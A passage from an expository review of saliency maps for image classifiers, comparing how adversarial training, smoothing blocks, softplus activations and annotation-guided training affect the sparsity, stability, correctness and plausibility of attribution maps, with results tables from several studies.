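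The table gives the results in that order. Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same importance and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all the importance. Relative output stability (ROS) divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so a lower value means a more stable map.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
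| Plain gradient: sparsity | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Plain gradient: ROS | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Integrated Gradients: sparsity | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients: ROS | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every type of map sparser. It also improved what Bhusal and colleagues call input-side stability, meaning that the maps changed less when noise was added to the images. The smoothing block improved this further. But ROS, their measure of output-side stability, got worse in all six comparisons. They conclude that the maps of adversarially trained networks can change even when the logits hardly do.

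The ROS formula may exaggerate this problem. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its logits by 1, which gives an ROS of 0.10. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 8% and 0.5, ROS rises to 0.16 even though the map is more stable. ROS also penalises sparser maps because they have many near-zero values, as it did with concentrated maps in the LATEC benchmark. A worse ROS therefore doesn't show that a viewer would see less stable maps.

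The smoothing block repairs only part of the loss. In the main results, it always improves ROS compared with adversarial training alone, but never matches the ordinary network. For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, the improvement is just 0.01, and placing the block deeper in the network makes ROS slightly worse than having no block. (A second table lists 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would beat the ordinary network.)

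Other filters gave mixed results. Networks with mean and median filters had a better ROS than the ordinary network on Imagenette, but on Fashion-MNIST their ROS for Integrated Gradients was worse than with adversarial training alone.

Correctness held up better. On ROAD, the removal test that fills in pixels from their neighbours, adversarial training raised the score by up to 0.07 in three of the six comparisons and changed it by at most 0.01 in the others. The smoothing block then raised the plain gradient's score on all three datasets but lowered Integrated Gradients' score on two.

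Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students used a five-point scale to rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
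| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

These ratings measure plausibility, because nobody tested whether the students understood the classifiers better. The trust ratings are a little worrying, since the students trusted the smoothed networks most and the ordinary ones least, even though the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. The smoothed networks resist adversarial attacks far better, but the students were judging individual classifications of ordinary test images.

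### Softer activations

Another way to remove sharp changes from a classifier is to replace its ReLUs. The softplus function rounds off the kink:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

The kinked classifier max(3x₁, 3x₂) equals 3x₂ + ReLU(3x₁ − 3x₂), so we can smooth it by replacing the ReLU with softplus. Softplus is close to a ReLU when its parameter β is large, and it curves more gently as β shrinks. With β = 0.9, the gradient is (1.52, 1.48) at the point (1.01, 1.00) and (1.48, 1.52) at (1.00, 1.01). The LIP ratio for this pair of points falls from 300 to about 4.

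Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound that gives the same number. For a score with a single activation, the gradient's rate of change is at most the activation's greatest curvature times the squared length of the weight vector. Softplus has a curvature of at most β/4, so the bound here is (0.9/4) × 18 = 4.05. A ReLU has no such bound because its slope jumps at zero.

The gradient is still exactly correct for the softened classifier, so the added stability doesn't make the explanation less correct. But the softened classifier is a different function, so its score at both points is 3.79 instead of 3.03.

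Mehrpanah and colleagues tested softplus on real images, using a simple convolutional network trained on Imagenette. They measured how grainy a map is by its expected frequency. Softplus with β = 0.9 lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202, while SmoothGrad on the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286. SmoothGrad also opened an explanation gap, which is always zero for a plain gradient.

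These networks weren't very accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60% validation accuracy on Imagenette to compare networks at a similar level. Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network reached 96% on the same dataset. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks until they stopped improving, softer activations led to lower accuracy. They attribute this to the networks being less able to learn fine detail. Some of the drop in accuracy could also come from the starting weights, since researchers have better methods of choosing these for ReLU networks.

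The benefit may not carry over to other designs either. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the smooth activation GELU gave a slightly higher expected frequency than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of what the theory predicts. The simple convolutional networks also had no batch normalisation, a common component that made maps much grainier when Mehrpanah and colleagues added it.

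### Training on human annotations

Neither adversarial training nor softplus tells a classifier which part of the image to use. Explanation-guided learning does this by adding a term to the training objective, as *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes:

loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between the attribution map and a marked region

The setting λ determines how much the mismatch matters. The marks have to be precise, because the same paper reports that imprecise masks from automatic segmentation can make the classifier worse.

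A classifier could satisfy this objective without changing the evidence it uses. Suppose its score rises steeply when a coloured patch begins to appear in an image, then stays flat as the rest of it appears. When the patch is fully visible, the gradient there is zero, so the map looks right even though the label depends on the patch.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how far this type of training changes the classifier and how far it only changes the map. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that matched the clothing's class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer with four objectives, separately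 and combined:

| Objective | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | classification errors when only the clothing is visible, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | predictions that favour any class when the clothing is covered |
| Invariance | importance outside the clothing |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the clothing's outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the outlines to make new training images, while invariance and alignment act directly on the map. During training, this map was the plain gradient.

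Sufficiency changed the classifier's behaviour most. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the label, while invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6. Dembinsky and colleagues call this accuracy "robustness", but it has nothing to do with the stability of maps, which they didn't measure. The small gains may be slightly inflated, because they chose the best of five values of λ using the same test set on which they report the improvement. (An appendix mentions the validation set instead.)

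To check which evidence the networks used, they compared accuracy on images showing only the clothing with accuracy on images showing only the shortcut. Sufficiency most reliably shifted ResNet18 towards relying on the clothing, especially for patches and for backgrounds that strongly matched the label. It worked less well for the colour cast, because isolating the clothing doesn't remove the tint on it.

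The order was reversed for plausibility, with invariance and alignment raising the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average and sufficiency having a smaller effect. The gains were clearest for gradient-based maps and weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. We would expect this if training partly adjusted the gradient without a matching change in what the network uses.

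The training objectives had no clear overall effect on correctness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity. Their metric gives a map a higher score if the predicted label changes quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when they are removed last, with the earliest removals counting most. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy when the shortcuts shifted and increased the classifier's reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. In another case, the combined objective improved everything except fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training increased the map's focus on the clothing more than the classifier's reliance on it.

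The metric itself may account for some of the fall. If a network relies on a small patch, removing the patch changes the label at once, so a map that marks it gets an excellent score. A network that recognises a shirt by its whole shape may still do so after losing the first few pixels, so even a perfect map scores lower. This makes fidelity scores hard to compare between networks that use different evidence, just as deletion scores are hard to compare between networks with different confidence.

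### Explaining a different classifier

A developer who is still choosing a classifier can decide whether making it easier to explain is worth some loss of accuracy. Tan and Tian say that a robust model gives stable explanations without extra effort, but developers may already have given up accuracy to make the model robust. Adversarial training and softer activations reduce the conflict between stability and correctness, but they don't ensure that the classifier uses the evidence people expect. Sufficiency training does more to change which evidence the classifier uses, but someone has to mark the right region first, and the shortcut has to be separable from that region.

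An auditor needs to explain a classifier that is already in use, and a map of a retrained network can't explain why the original assigned its labels. Retraining can change many of those labels. In Nourelahi and colleagues' study, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, so at least 20% of the photographs must have received a different label. For Bhusal and colleagues' smoothed network on Imagenette, the figure is at least 30%.

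An auditor could soften the network's activations only while computing the map. But as Wang and colleagues note, using softplus approximates the averaging in SmoothGrad, so the map would again describe a smoothed copy of the network.

Sometimes the goal is to change the classifier. If an X-ray network relies on a timestamp, removing timestamps from the training images may fix it. But finding the fault requires a correct map of the original network.

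Wang and colleagues also propose methods that leave the classifier unchanged. They search for the nearest image that gets a different label and either compute the gradient there or use that image as the reference for Integrated Gradients. On ordinary networks, the Integrated Gradients version was more plausible than earlier attribution methods because it located objects better. Finding the exact nearest image is computationally infeasible for large networks, so they use the closest one found by several adversarial attacks. The resulting map shows what separates the image from a neighbouring class, which may not be the comparison the auditor cares about.
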